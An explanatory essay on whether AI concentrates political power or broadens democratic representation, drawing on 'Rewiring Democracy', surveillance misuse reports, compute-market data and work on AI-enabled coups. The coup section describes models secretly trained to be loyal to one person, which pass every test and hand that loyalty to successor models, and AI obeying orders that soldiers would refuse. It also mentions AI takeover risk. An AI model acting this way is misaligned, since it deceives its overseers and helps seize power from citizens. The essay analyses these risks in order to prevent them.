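# Whether AI concentrates political power or makes democratic representation more inclusive

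## What it means for AI to concentrate power or widen representation

Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions. Candidates, lobbyists, officials and voters have begun to use them. People who study politics and technology disagree about whether this will leave political power in fewer hands or give a say to people whom governments have tended to ignore. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who wrote *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), think either could happen, depending on who uses AI, what the law lets them do with it and whether the public has AI of its own.

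George Hubac, a former maths teacher who had never stood for office before, ran in 2026 for the Democratic nomination in Florida's third congressional district. He had no large staff and no political committee to write his policy papers. On his campaign website, he writes that he used Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, to research federal programmes, draft policy, analyse budgets and build the site, and that he could not have got ready to run without AI.

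The other user worked for what Anthropic believes was a Chinese intelligence operation on religious affairs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a single operator had Claude turn sources in several languages into files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file followed a template, with a space for leverage that officials could use against the person. The unit, which had once consisted of many teams of analysts, was now one office that produced thousands of investigations a month. This account comes from the company's own monitoring of its customers, and Anthropic says it picked notable cases, not typical ones. Still, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) had already described similar users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, though they mostly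 wanted ChatGPT to draft proposals for monitoring tools and did not use it for the monitoring itself.

Hubac and the Chinese operator got much the same thing out of Claude, namely work that used to need a staff.

### Democracy as an information system

Schneier's analysis in the Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* starts from a description of democracy as an information system, which takes in information about what people want, combines it through a fair procedure, and produces a set of policies. When a town sets its tax rate, for example, votes, letters, polls and lobbyists carry part of the residents' views to the council, a voting rule reduces them to one number, and clerks then collect the tax. *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, an earlier talk by Schneier, adds a further step, in which the system gathers feedback on how well its policies work.

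If that is what democracy is, any technology that changes how people gather, move or process information will change some part of democracy. Schneier's examples include the voting booth, the train and television.

In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2025) rejects the premise that people arrive with finished preferences for a government to count. She argues that they form their preferences in the course of governing, by arguing with one another. She also argues that clerks make policy while carrying it out, and that some interests conflict in ways that better information cannot resolve. She notes that the book's list of democracy's purposes omits preventing tyranny and protecting minorities.

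This weakens the information picture as an account of what democracy is for. The picture is more useful for identifying where AI can enter democratic government, and Eubanks's clerk is one example.

### Where AI can enter

AI can influence people's opinions before anyone counts them. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI already selects the news people read and moderates their conversations online. One chapter observes that public debate favours those who know the right vocabulary, and looks at how a model could help everyone else turn their experience into an argument. People can also use this ability to fake public opinion. Anthropic banned an account that used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, all meant to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans. As far as the company could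 tell, no real people paid attention to the posts.

Campaigns have adopted AI quickly. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* cites a survey of American political consultants in which 83% said they regularly used it for work, up 24 percentage points from a year earlier. In Maine, the Bangor Daily News found that a congressional campaign had used Claude to build an interactive website against an opponent in under a week. The campaign manager compared the tool to an extra member of staff. AI can also be inexpensive; the Maine Republican Party paid OpenAI almost $800 over two months. But established candidates already hire consultants, so the survey is weak evidence about whether AI helps newcomers gain ground.

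Voters use the same tools to decide how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Los Angeles woman facing dozens of local contests photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. At first she got no recommendation, because AI companies train their models to avoid political questions that could expose a bias. By October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) was describing voters who wanted AI to research their ballots and even to choose for them. The answers can be badly wrong. When Hubac asked the free version of Google's Gemini about his own candidacy, it made up quotations from him and listed another candidate's job as his. A subtler problem is that a company's decision about how its model should handle such questions applies to every voter who asks.

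Lobbying depends heavily on knowing which bill matters and when. In the interview *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders says that Massachusetts legislators file about 8,000 bills a year, and a citizen who wants to influence one of them has to work out alone what it does and whether it is likely to pass. Sanders has represented a project that uses AI to explain the bills to anyone, though lobbying firms can use the same software. Schneier hopes that legislators who can draft bills with AI will rely less on lobbyists.

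AI has already changed how law is written in at least one small city. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on 1,974 ChatGPT sessions that Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, released after a public records request. In December 2025, Spell wanted rules for data centres. He found a set that another Georgia county was considering and told ChatGPT to rewrite it for Kingsland, which took less than a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 within three months, and one member praised the work without knowing who had put it together. The councillors still voted on the ordinance, but most of its wording came from one official and a chatbot.

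Most people deal with government through its administration. More than 40% of US public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to figures cited by Transformer. Sanders thinks faster decisions on disability benefits could save lives, since tens of thousands of Americans die each year waiting for one, but he recognizes that a biased system would refuse people just as fast. AI brings a similar mix of promise and risk to the courts. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0* says AI already helps judges interpret legal language, while *Rewiring Democracy*, in Eubanks's summary, warns that the poorest litigants might end up with shoddy digital lawyers and everybody else with human ones.

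### Power, concentration and inclusive representation

Political power is the ability to decide or change what a government does. A minister has a lot of it, a voter has a little, and a lobbyist who gets one clause rewritten has some without holding office.

Power becomes concentrated when fewer people or organisations hold a growing share of that ability *and* fewer others can check them. The second condition matters because many respectable democracies concentrate power on purpose. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists concentrated power among the core values of majoritarian democracy, along with majority rule and efficient decisions. In that type, one party wins and governs more or less alone, but it faces the voters again a few years later. The worry is about power that nobody can take back. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language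 models help users who seek to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition of the extreme case, in which, roughly, someone gains power (acquisition), others lose theirs (disempowerment), and the arrangement becomes hard to undo (entrenchment).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold someone accountable for them.

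Representation is inclusive to the extent that public decisions respond to more of the population, including groups that governments seldom heard before. It can become more inclusive even as power becomes more concentrated. Suppose seven councillors set a town's budget after a meeting that fifty residents attend. The town then buys an AI system that can summarise comments from five thousand residents, and the council is so impressed that it leaves the decision to the mayor alone. If the mayor follows what the residents wrote, representation has become more inclusive, although one person now decides instead of seven. If the mayor ignores them, power has become more concentrated and representation is no more inclusive, because the residents were consulted but their comments didn't affect the decision.

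Political scientists have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Polyarchy* (1971), Robert Dahl placed regimes on two scales: how far a regime lets opponents compete with it in public, and how much of the population may take part on more or less equal terms. The Soviet Union ranked high on the second scale but low on the first, because almost every adult could vote but there was no opposition party to vote for. Dahl's first scale is close to the part of concentration that concerns checks on power, though it is not quite the same as concentration itself.

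### What would count as a measure

The most direct test of representation is whose preferences predict policy. Suppose a researcher collects 100 proposals on which richer and poorer citizens disagree, and finds that the government sided with the richer group on 80 of them. If that figure fell to 60 some years later, it would be evidence that the government had begun to respond to more people. The test has to use proposals on which the groups disagree, because where they agree, a government that listens only to the rich will appear to listen to the poor as well. Eubanks's objection also applies to this test, because if AI persuades people to want what the government was going to do anyway, the government will appear highly responsive.

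A second measure is who can enter politics, including how many candidates are standing for the first time, what they did before, and how much money and help they needed. It bears on both representation and concentration, since a challenger is a check on whoever holds the seat. Existing data are too coarse to detect an effect of AI. A dataset carried by the Quality of Government Institute combines 13 to 15 indicators of democracy into scores for Dahl's two scales, but it scores whole countries and stops in 2000. Entering a race also doesn't mean winning it. AI may well have got Hubac onto the ballot, but he gained no power over what the government does, since the Florida Department of State's *2026 Primary Election* (2026) results show that he finished last of four candidates, with 4,458 votes, or 9.74%.

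Measuring concentration also requires counting how many people must cooperate before an order takes effect. For the simpler case of a committee, *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) starts from "minimal winning coalitions", groups that can pass a proposal together but would fail if any one member left. It gives each coalition equal weight and splits that weight equally among its members. Each person's share of power is the total weight they receive, and the concentration score is the sum of the squared shares.

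In a committee of three where any two members can pass a proposal, each has a share of 1/3, and the score is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. If one member, A, gets a veto, the only minimal winning coalitions left are A with B and A with C. A's share is then 1/2, B and C have 1/4 each, and the score rises to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, compared with 1 for a lone ruler.

The paper acknowledges that the score leaves out how many members must agree before a body can act. A nine-member body scores 1/9 whether it needs all nine votes or only five, because its members are equals in both cases, but it is far easier to pass something with five. That difference matters most to anyone worried about a government that can act without its own officials, so the number of members who must agree has to be reported alongside the score.

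Sanders argues that layers of human bureaucracy have sheltered American democracy from authoritarian impulses in the executive, because a new policy takes time to filter down through them. Automation, he says, could replace many layers with a single lever. The Chinese religious affairs unit is a small example of AI reducing the number of people a government needs. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. On the definition above, power can still become more concentrated, because each analyst the office no longer needs is a person who might have refused, stalled or talked to a journalist, though perhaps none of them would have.

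### AI at the end of 2026

By December 2026 language models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. The strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind. That lag may matter less than it seems, at least for surveillance, since all of the surveillance cases that Anthropic reported in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and none involved its most capable ones. In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service.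 Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform stayed in service because it runs on a model on the operator's own machines.

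## The view that AI strengthens whoever uses it

In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue, roughly, that AI gives its users more power to do whatever they were already trying to do, because it changes how quickly, how widely and how well they can do political work. That would explain how the same model could help both a first-time candidate in Florida and a surveillance office in China. They conclude that whether democracy gains depends on who uses AI and under what rules, so regulation and public alternatives to commercial AI will decide the outcome.

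### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

Schneier and Sanders sort the changes to political work under these four headings. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders explains speed as making decisions faster, scale as doing more tasks at once, scope as doing more kinds of task, and sophistication as weighing more factors than the five to seven ideas a person can keep in mind. For a council clerk who reads letters about bus routes, a language model could read each letter in a second (speed), read letters about every route in the city at once (scale), translate those in Polish and draft replies (scope), and compare each complaint with the timetable, passenger numbers and budget (sophistication).

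AI can strengthen whoever uses it even if it is no better than a person at the task. On the podcast Practical AI in January 2026, Schneier gave the example of spam filters. Trained people are better at spotting spam, but nobody could hire enough of them to check a million emails a second. For any use of AI, Schneier asks what the alternative is. At a Canadian hospital, emergency doctors wrote poor handover reports, so the hospital tried an AI that listened in the room and drafted the reports for them to correct. According to Schneier, the new reports had fewer mistakes.

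A large enough difference in degree can also become a difference in kind. Governments once hired people to follow suspects. Phones then let governments track where almost everyone was, but someone still had to listen to the conversations. Schneier fears that AI will do the listening, letting governments spy on whole populations as well as track them.

### Who gets the extra power

In an interview with Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders says that AI carries out one person's command with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than any one human could. People with little power can benefit, but Sanders thinks the powerful are better placed to. In Massachusetts, some of Sanders's colleagues are testing AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals. The ruler of Dubai has promised to use AI for a legislative plan that covers local and federal law. Sanders cannot do the same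 with ChatGPT, however good it gets, because the software only helps the ruler exercise an authority to make law that Sanders does not have.

Elected leaders can gain in a similar way if automation gives them the single point of control over the bureaucracy that Sanders fears. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders cite Ohio, which has spent five years using AI to revise its administrative code and delete millions of words that officials considered outdated or redundant. Another government could use the same method to delete every rule that holds businesses accountable.

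Their examples of outsiders are mostly candidates. Glenn Cook in Georgia and Shamaine Daniels in Pennsylvania both ran against incumbents in 2024 and used AI for personalised robocalls, blog posts and podcasts in the candidate's own voice. In Tokyo, the engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor with an AI avatar that answered more than 8,000 questions. He finished fifth in a field of about 50 and has since won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament.

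### Tax returns and disability claims

AI can help people file their taxes and help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, look for fraud. It can also help people commit fraud, and Schneier notes that the amount they can hide is roughly proportional to their income. If software let everyone hide an extra 5% of their income, someone earning $50,000 would hide $2,500 and someone earning $5 million would hide $250,000. Even if the software were free, it would be worth a hundred times as much to the richer person. Better fraud detection would not solve the problem, because the IRS is short of money. Schneier blames this on Congress, whose members take donations from people who gain from weak enforcement.

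Disability benefits are the more hopeful example. Some applicants die waiting for a decision. Sanders would have the law set shorter deadlines for routine decisions, especially where most applicants eventually succeed. An agency could meet those deadlines by using AI or by hiring more people.

Sanders worries about biased refusals, but there are other dangers. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, which the book also covers, the government mistakenly sent hundreds of thousands of people notices to repay benefits. Eubanks adds that automated decisions work badly for people far from the average, who presumably include many disabled applicants. Sanders's restriction to routine cases partly meets this objection, as long as somebody can tell which cases are routine.

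Whether AI is used to approve disability claims quickly or to refuse them quickly, its user is the agency, not the applicant. The applicant's position therefore can't be inferred directly from the view that AI strengthens its users. It depends on deadlines, rights of appeal and what the agency wants.

### The four-part plan

Since the outcome depends on choices, Schneier and Sanders ask citizens to make four of them:

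- **Resist** harmful uses, such as facial recognition that automates surveillance.
- **Seek responsible uses** that help government serve people, such as translation and faster decisions.
- **Reform the AI ecosystem**, so that developers are more open about how they build models and the public can oversee them.
- **Renovate democracy** where AI makes it vulnerable. Rules on political advertising, for instance, did not anticipate deepfakes, which are realistic AI fakes of real people.

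Schneier told Jacobsen that renovation felt the most urgent, and that most of the changes it needs would not be specific to AI.

In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders want regulators to focus less on the size of models and more on what people and organisations do with them. They also want governments to build their own AI and offer it alongside commercial models, which would then have to match it on openness and availability. They admit that a government could build such a model to oppress its own citizens. By November 2026, they had turned these ideas into a platform for the Democratic Party in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), which calls for curbing the power of big technology companies, building AI that works for everyone, and putting people in charge of where it is used.

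Reviewers have generally liked the book's account of the problem more than its proposed solutions. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025) calls it unfortunate that the part on making AI safe for democracy is the book's shortest, and expresses doubt that the US government will pass anything close to the European Union's AI Act. The otherwise favourable *Book Review* calls some of the proposals more aspirational than achievable, including overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court ruling that freed corporations to spend on elections.

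Rules are supposed to decide who gains from AI, but those who gain can also influence the rules. In Sanders's example, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to stop states from regulating AI, and a moratorium on state laws then appeared among the administration's proposals. Schneier (2026), in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, accepts much of this, writing that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done". The plan looks more plausible in countries where money has less influence on politics, and Schneier expects public AI to come from those countries, not the United States.

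### The warning to people who refuse AI

Sanders understands why many people he knows are sceptical of AI, but he worries that if a whole political faction refuses to use it, the other side will have abilities that faction lacks. At Data & Society's event *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), Schneier added that people who see AI only as propaganda, bias or extraction will not be able to steer it. The pair's model for engagement is the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, which won film and television writers both protection against being replaced by AI and the right to use it themselves.

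Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, also expected one party, probably the Republicans, to do most of the AI campaigning that year, and thought this could give it a systematic advantage. But voters swung heavily to the Democrats. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because many other things affect elections and nobody has shown that Republicans used AI more. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, another essay on Schneier's website, had already given a reason to doubt the forecast: Startup Caucus, a Republican investor in campaign technology, had announced only one investment since 2022, of $50,000. The same essay cautions that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later.

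Opposing AI can win votes too. Schneier and Sanders themselves list four Democrats who won Senate seats after campaigning against giveaways to technology billionaires. A candidate can campaign this way and still use ChatGPT to write speeches.

### What "power-enhancing" leaves open

In a hypothetical dispute over a zoning law, one side has 90 units of influence and the other has 10, so the larger side holds 90% of the total before AI becomes available. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure influence this precisely.

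| What AI does | Larger side | Smaller side | Larger side's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Triples both | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Adds 50 to each | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Multiplies the larger by 5 and the smaller by 2 | 450 | 20 | about 96% |
| Triples the larger, while the smaller refuses AI | 270 | 10 | about 96% |

AI strengthens everyone who uses it in all four rows, yet the larger side's share of influence can stay the same, fall or rise. If AI multiplies the larger side's influence by *m* and the smaller side's by *n*, the ratio of their influence goes from 9 to 9 × *m*/*n*. Whether influence becomes more concentrated therefore depends on *m*/*n*, however large both multipliers are. The last row illustrates Sanders's warning with numbers and shows that refusing AI can be as bad for the smaller side as using it less well.

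The book's examples belong in different rows. Hiding taxes is close to the first, because everyone gains in proportion to what they have. A candidate who gets a website and a policy paper for almost nothing is closer to the second, since established campaigns already had both. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a similar possibility, in which AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, and citizens use it to check politicians' statements against the evidence and against what those politicians said in the past. Page also describes a bad scenario that resembles George Orwell's *1984*. The book's example of the ruler of Dubai looks more like the third row.

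Absolute gains can also cancel out. Brazil's courts started using AI to assign judges and move documents, and judgments that used to take two or three years now come faster. But lawyers used AI to file more cases. Schneier still counts this as more justice, which seems fair if the extra cases have merit, but we can't tell from this whether ordinary litigants gained relative to the government or companies.

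Schneier and Sanders have a view about which row is most likely. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* quotes their conclusion about legislation, that "AI will tend to concentrate political influence among the powerful elite" unless democracies prevent it. They also write that AI lets everyone use resources more efficiently and that this especially helps those who have the most resources. These are further claims about *m* and *n*, and they need their own evidence.

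### A claim that fits any outcome

It is hard to think of a result that would count against the claim that AI strengthens whoever uses it. The claim fits both legislators who use AI to write better laws and lobbyists who use it to get their way more often. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* criticizes the book for repeatedly presenting a democratic use of AI and then showing how someone could use it for the opposite purpose. Even the admiring *Review of Rewiring Democracy* mentions how often the words "could" and "should" appear.

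Schneier and his co-author answer that they are describing a choice, not making a prediction. Schneier writes that he could describe how AI supports authoritarianism in as much detail as the book describes its benefits, and that society can choose between them. This is reasonable advice, but it means that examples alone cannot support the argument. Since the book came out, *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator* (Schneier, 2026) has listed further case studies by the pair from Japan, Switzerland, Brazil and Scotland. They chose these as examples of democratic technology, so the cases show that good uses exist but not how common they are. Testing the argument would require comparing how much the same AI adds to the influence of a rich group and a poor one.

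### Whether AI is neutral between its users

Some technologies may favour certain users regardless of what anyone intends. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes how industrialisation brought workers together in cities and made states depend on ordinary people's labour, taxes and military service. This gave citizens leverage over governments that might otherwise have ignored them, although nobody had built factories for that purpose. If AI lets governments depend on fewer people, citizens could lose some of that leverage, even under a well-meaning government.

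Schneier agrees with the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who wrote in 1985 that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral. He says that the outcome depends partly on what AI makes easy but mostly on the economic system around it. *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, by Schneier and Sanders, describes the news app Artifact, which let readers flag a misleading headline and had AI rewrite it more accurately. Other companies used AI to produce clickbait because they wanted something different from their readers.

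This answer works less well for automation inside government. Schneier and Sanders say that automation by its *nature* gives people at the top more control over what happens below them. That would be true in a publicly owned health service as well as in a private insurer, so changing the economic system would not remove the problem.

Diab (2026), in a review that shares the book's title, raises a related difficulty. The book predicts that AI will spread from the bottom up, much as the internet did, but a few companies control the most powerful systems. On Practical AI, Schneier blamed the market for this, not the technology, and guessed that cheap, specialised models would make the giant ones "archaic" within a few years. He also thought large language models had reached a plateau, but Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR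 has since found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace.

### When the user is not in charge

A company that supplies an AI can also influence what the AI does for the user. In their book, Schneier and Sanders imagine businesses using an AI arbitrator to settle small disputes, even several times a week. They point out that the firm selling the service would have reasons to favor its powerful customers, so the weaker business might be using an AI that strengthens the other side. They propose a right to appeal to a human.

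Diab goes further and argues that language models differ from radio and the railway because they can act as agents and not only carry messages. If an agent pursues something that nobody asked for, we can no longer infer who gains power from who uses it. Schneier and Sanders reply that AIs have no agency beyond what people choose to give them, and that the law should therefore bind the people who make those choices. Schneier would also make AI companies liable for the effects of their products.

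Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about how much freedom they give an agent, but it depends on a court being able to act after the harm. Some people in the industry now fear losing control of AI altogether. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned in November 2026 of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. The warning is a judgement, but if it proved right, there would be no user the law could usefully hold responsible.

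## The view that AI will concentrate power unless it is stopped

Other writers see a stronger tendency towards concentration than Schneier and Sanders do, and some doubt that anyone yet knows how to resist it. One argument is that only a few companies can afford to build the best models. Another is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose help every ruler has needed so far. A third is that markets and governments could gradually stop needing people. These arguments don't depend on each other, and a remedy for one danger can make another worse.

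### Why a few companies build the leading models

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that five companies already control the models that other AI products build on because computing is so expensive, and that this concentration will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established".

A company pays once to train a model, and each answer after that costs it little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that the average cost per user therefore falls as the number of users grows. If training costs $1 billion and serving one user for a year costs $10, a company with 10 million users must charge each $110 to break even, while a rival with 100 million users can charge $20. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that this advantage grows over time, because better models attract customers, whose money pays for more chips and data centres. Epoch AI,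 a research group that tracks computing for AI, estimates the capital cost of a single Amazon site for Anthropic at $35 billion.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies working alone built 87 of them, and universities working alone built one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Fifty came from the United States and 30 from China. Researchers choose the models by hand, so the list is not a census, but it is very unlikely to have missed many leading models built by universities. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the companies' claims about them.

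Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that these two used 15–20% of the total, and that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than everyone else. Purely as an illustration, Epoch supposes that they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share would then pass 80% within five years. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and nobody knows whether it can keep growing.

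Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the index that competition authorities use. Like the committee score described earlier, the index is a sum of squared shares, but its maximum is 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

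| Market | Score | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

The score for models is probably too low because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the company's own app. Still, it is clear enough that the companies people argue about face several competitors, while some of their suppliers face almost none.

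### From market power to political power

A company can dominate a market without controlling what a government does, so the argument must also explain how market power becomes political power. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. AI companies now spend money on elections. Industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has also tripled since 2017, while the presence of neutral academics has fallen sharply, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which draws on the Stanford survey. Legislators will find it harder to question what industry witnesses tell them if nobody else at the hearing has seen how the models work.

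The bottom row of the table is a reason for caution about this step. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of those machines, yet the Dutch government decides which countries may buy its best ones. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. The Chinese government, not the refiners, put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and stopped exports to the United States in 2024. In both cases, control of a bottleneck has mostly added to the power of a state. An AI company may be different because its product can write laws and persuade voters, but people who make this argument have to show that.

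### Rivals, cheaper models and open weights

The best reply to the market argument is that the leading companies are rivals. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those in chess. In March 2026, Stanford HAI found that the top four companies' ratings ranged from 1,503 for Anthropic to 1,481 for OpenAI. With those ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to an answer from DeepSeek, a Chinese company rated 1,424, about 61% of the time.

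Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the frontier either. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Open-weight models spread access to AI more than control over its development. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracked downloads, found that influence over open models had moved from large companies towards independent developers, but warned that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen might be concentrating it again.

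Cheaper methods help smaller developers catch up. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. So building the best model is getting more expensive, even as matching last year's gets cheaper. How much that matters depends on the use. A candidate who wants a policy paper can manage with last year's model, but someone trying to break into a well-defended government network may need the newest one.

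The advantage of size could also shrink. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that companies can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one, as well as by training it more. In the earlier example, if training cost $100 million and serving a user cost $100 a year, the company with 10 million users would still have to charge $110. Its larger rival would have to charge $101 instead of $20, which would reduce its price advantage from $90 to $9.

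People who worry about concentration reply that companies can compete for customers and still want the same laws. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI developers have an incentive to resist some kinds of regulation for the sake of future profits. The rivals also depend on one another. Anthropic competes with Google but rents chips from it, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI. Rivalry between companies also does not spread power between countries. Akimitsu's concentration score for developers grouped by nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, with nearly all of the leading models coming from the United States and China.

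Competition among AI companies seems to offer good protection against one company dictating terms to everyone, but poor protection against a handful of companies that agree about how governments should treat them. Antitrust law is similarly limited, because it can break up a monopoly more easily than it can stop several firms from lobbying for the same thing.

### Rulers who no longer need help

Even a dictator needs other people to guard prisons, collect taxes and read letters. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in the Soviet Union wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this dependence restrains a government. The government has to avoid antagonising its own forces and the people they come from, and individual soldiers or police officers can refuse a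 particular order. If AI did their work, both restraints would weaken. Sanders's worry about automated bureaucracy involves a less dramatic form of the same dependence on people, as does the Chinese office that replaced teams of analysts with one operator.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI is more capable than people across most kinds of work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

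A head of state could replace people with machines openly designed to obey one person. The armed forces would adopt AI because it is faster and cheaper, or because a rival country has done so. If nobody insisted on safeguards, the systems would take orders from the top of the chain of command. They could then carry out an order that human soldiers would have refused. Automating a small part of the forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

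The head of an AI company, or someone else with control over training, could instead make a model *secretly* loyal to them. The model would behave normally in every test, and the government would buy it and install it in military equipment. It would act on that loyalty only when the person needed it to. Developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, so such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors without further human help.

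Other plotters might have better AI than everyone else. A few senior people in a company or a government could keep to themselves a system that is better than humans at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They could use it to gain money and allies, discredit opponents and break into other people's computers until they were strong enough to take over. Depending on where they started, they could turn the existing armed forces against the government, build forces of their own, or dismantle the checks on an office they already held.

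Armies still consist mostly of people, so an army of loyal machines is some way off. But exclusive access to advanced AI requires no robots, and the leading developers already have models they have not released. The four-month lag of open-weight models hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax return, but it might be long enough for a coup if the capabilities gained in those months were large.

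All of this assumes that AI would obey orders that people would refuse. Developers could train their models to refuse to take part in a coup. Every copy of a model would respond the same way, which would make this training more dependable than a soldier's conscience in one respect, but also means that every copy would obey if the training failed or someone with access removed it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want companies to audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

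### Whether law and courts could stop a coup

Coups are already illegal, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, thinks legislatures and courts can make AI answer to the law as they have made banks and drug companies do, but that they will need new methods. Governments need information about AI models to regulate them, and the United States has no register of advanced models. Hadfield proposes a register in which developers would have to tell the government how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt the use of a dangerous one by suspending its registration.

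This would make a secret loyalty harder to hide, though the developer who planted it would be filling in the form. It would do less to stop a president from misusing AI, because Hadfield's register is confidential to the government, so the information would go to the executive branch unless legislators or judges also had a right to see it.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is much more pessimistic. Law works by setting rules for people and punishing those who break them, but an AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. Veitch concludes that the power of autonomous AI will fall entirely outside the distinction between legal and illegal, under both authoritarian and democratic governments. This seems too strong for a coup in which a person seeks power and instructs the AI, because a court could easily find that person's conduct illegal.

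Courts rely on officials, police and soldiers to carry out their rulings. If AI systems that answer to the president replace those people, a ruling against the president will have no effect. Law can therefore replace the check those people provided only if someone has arranged beforehand for those systems to obey the courts too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would like governments and companies to settle such rules early, while most powerful people still don't know who could seize power and have reason to fear that it would be someone else.

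### A slow loss of influence

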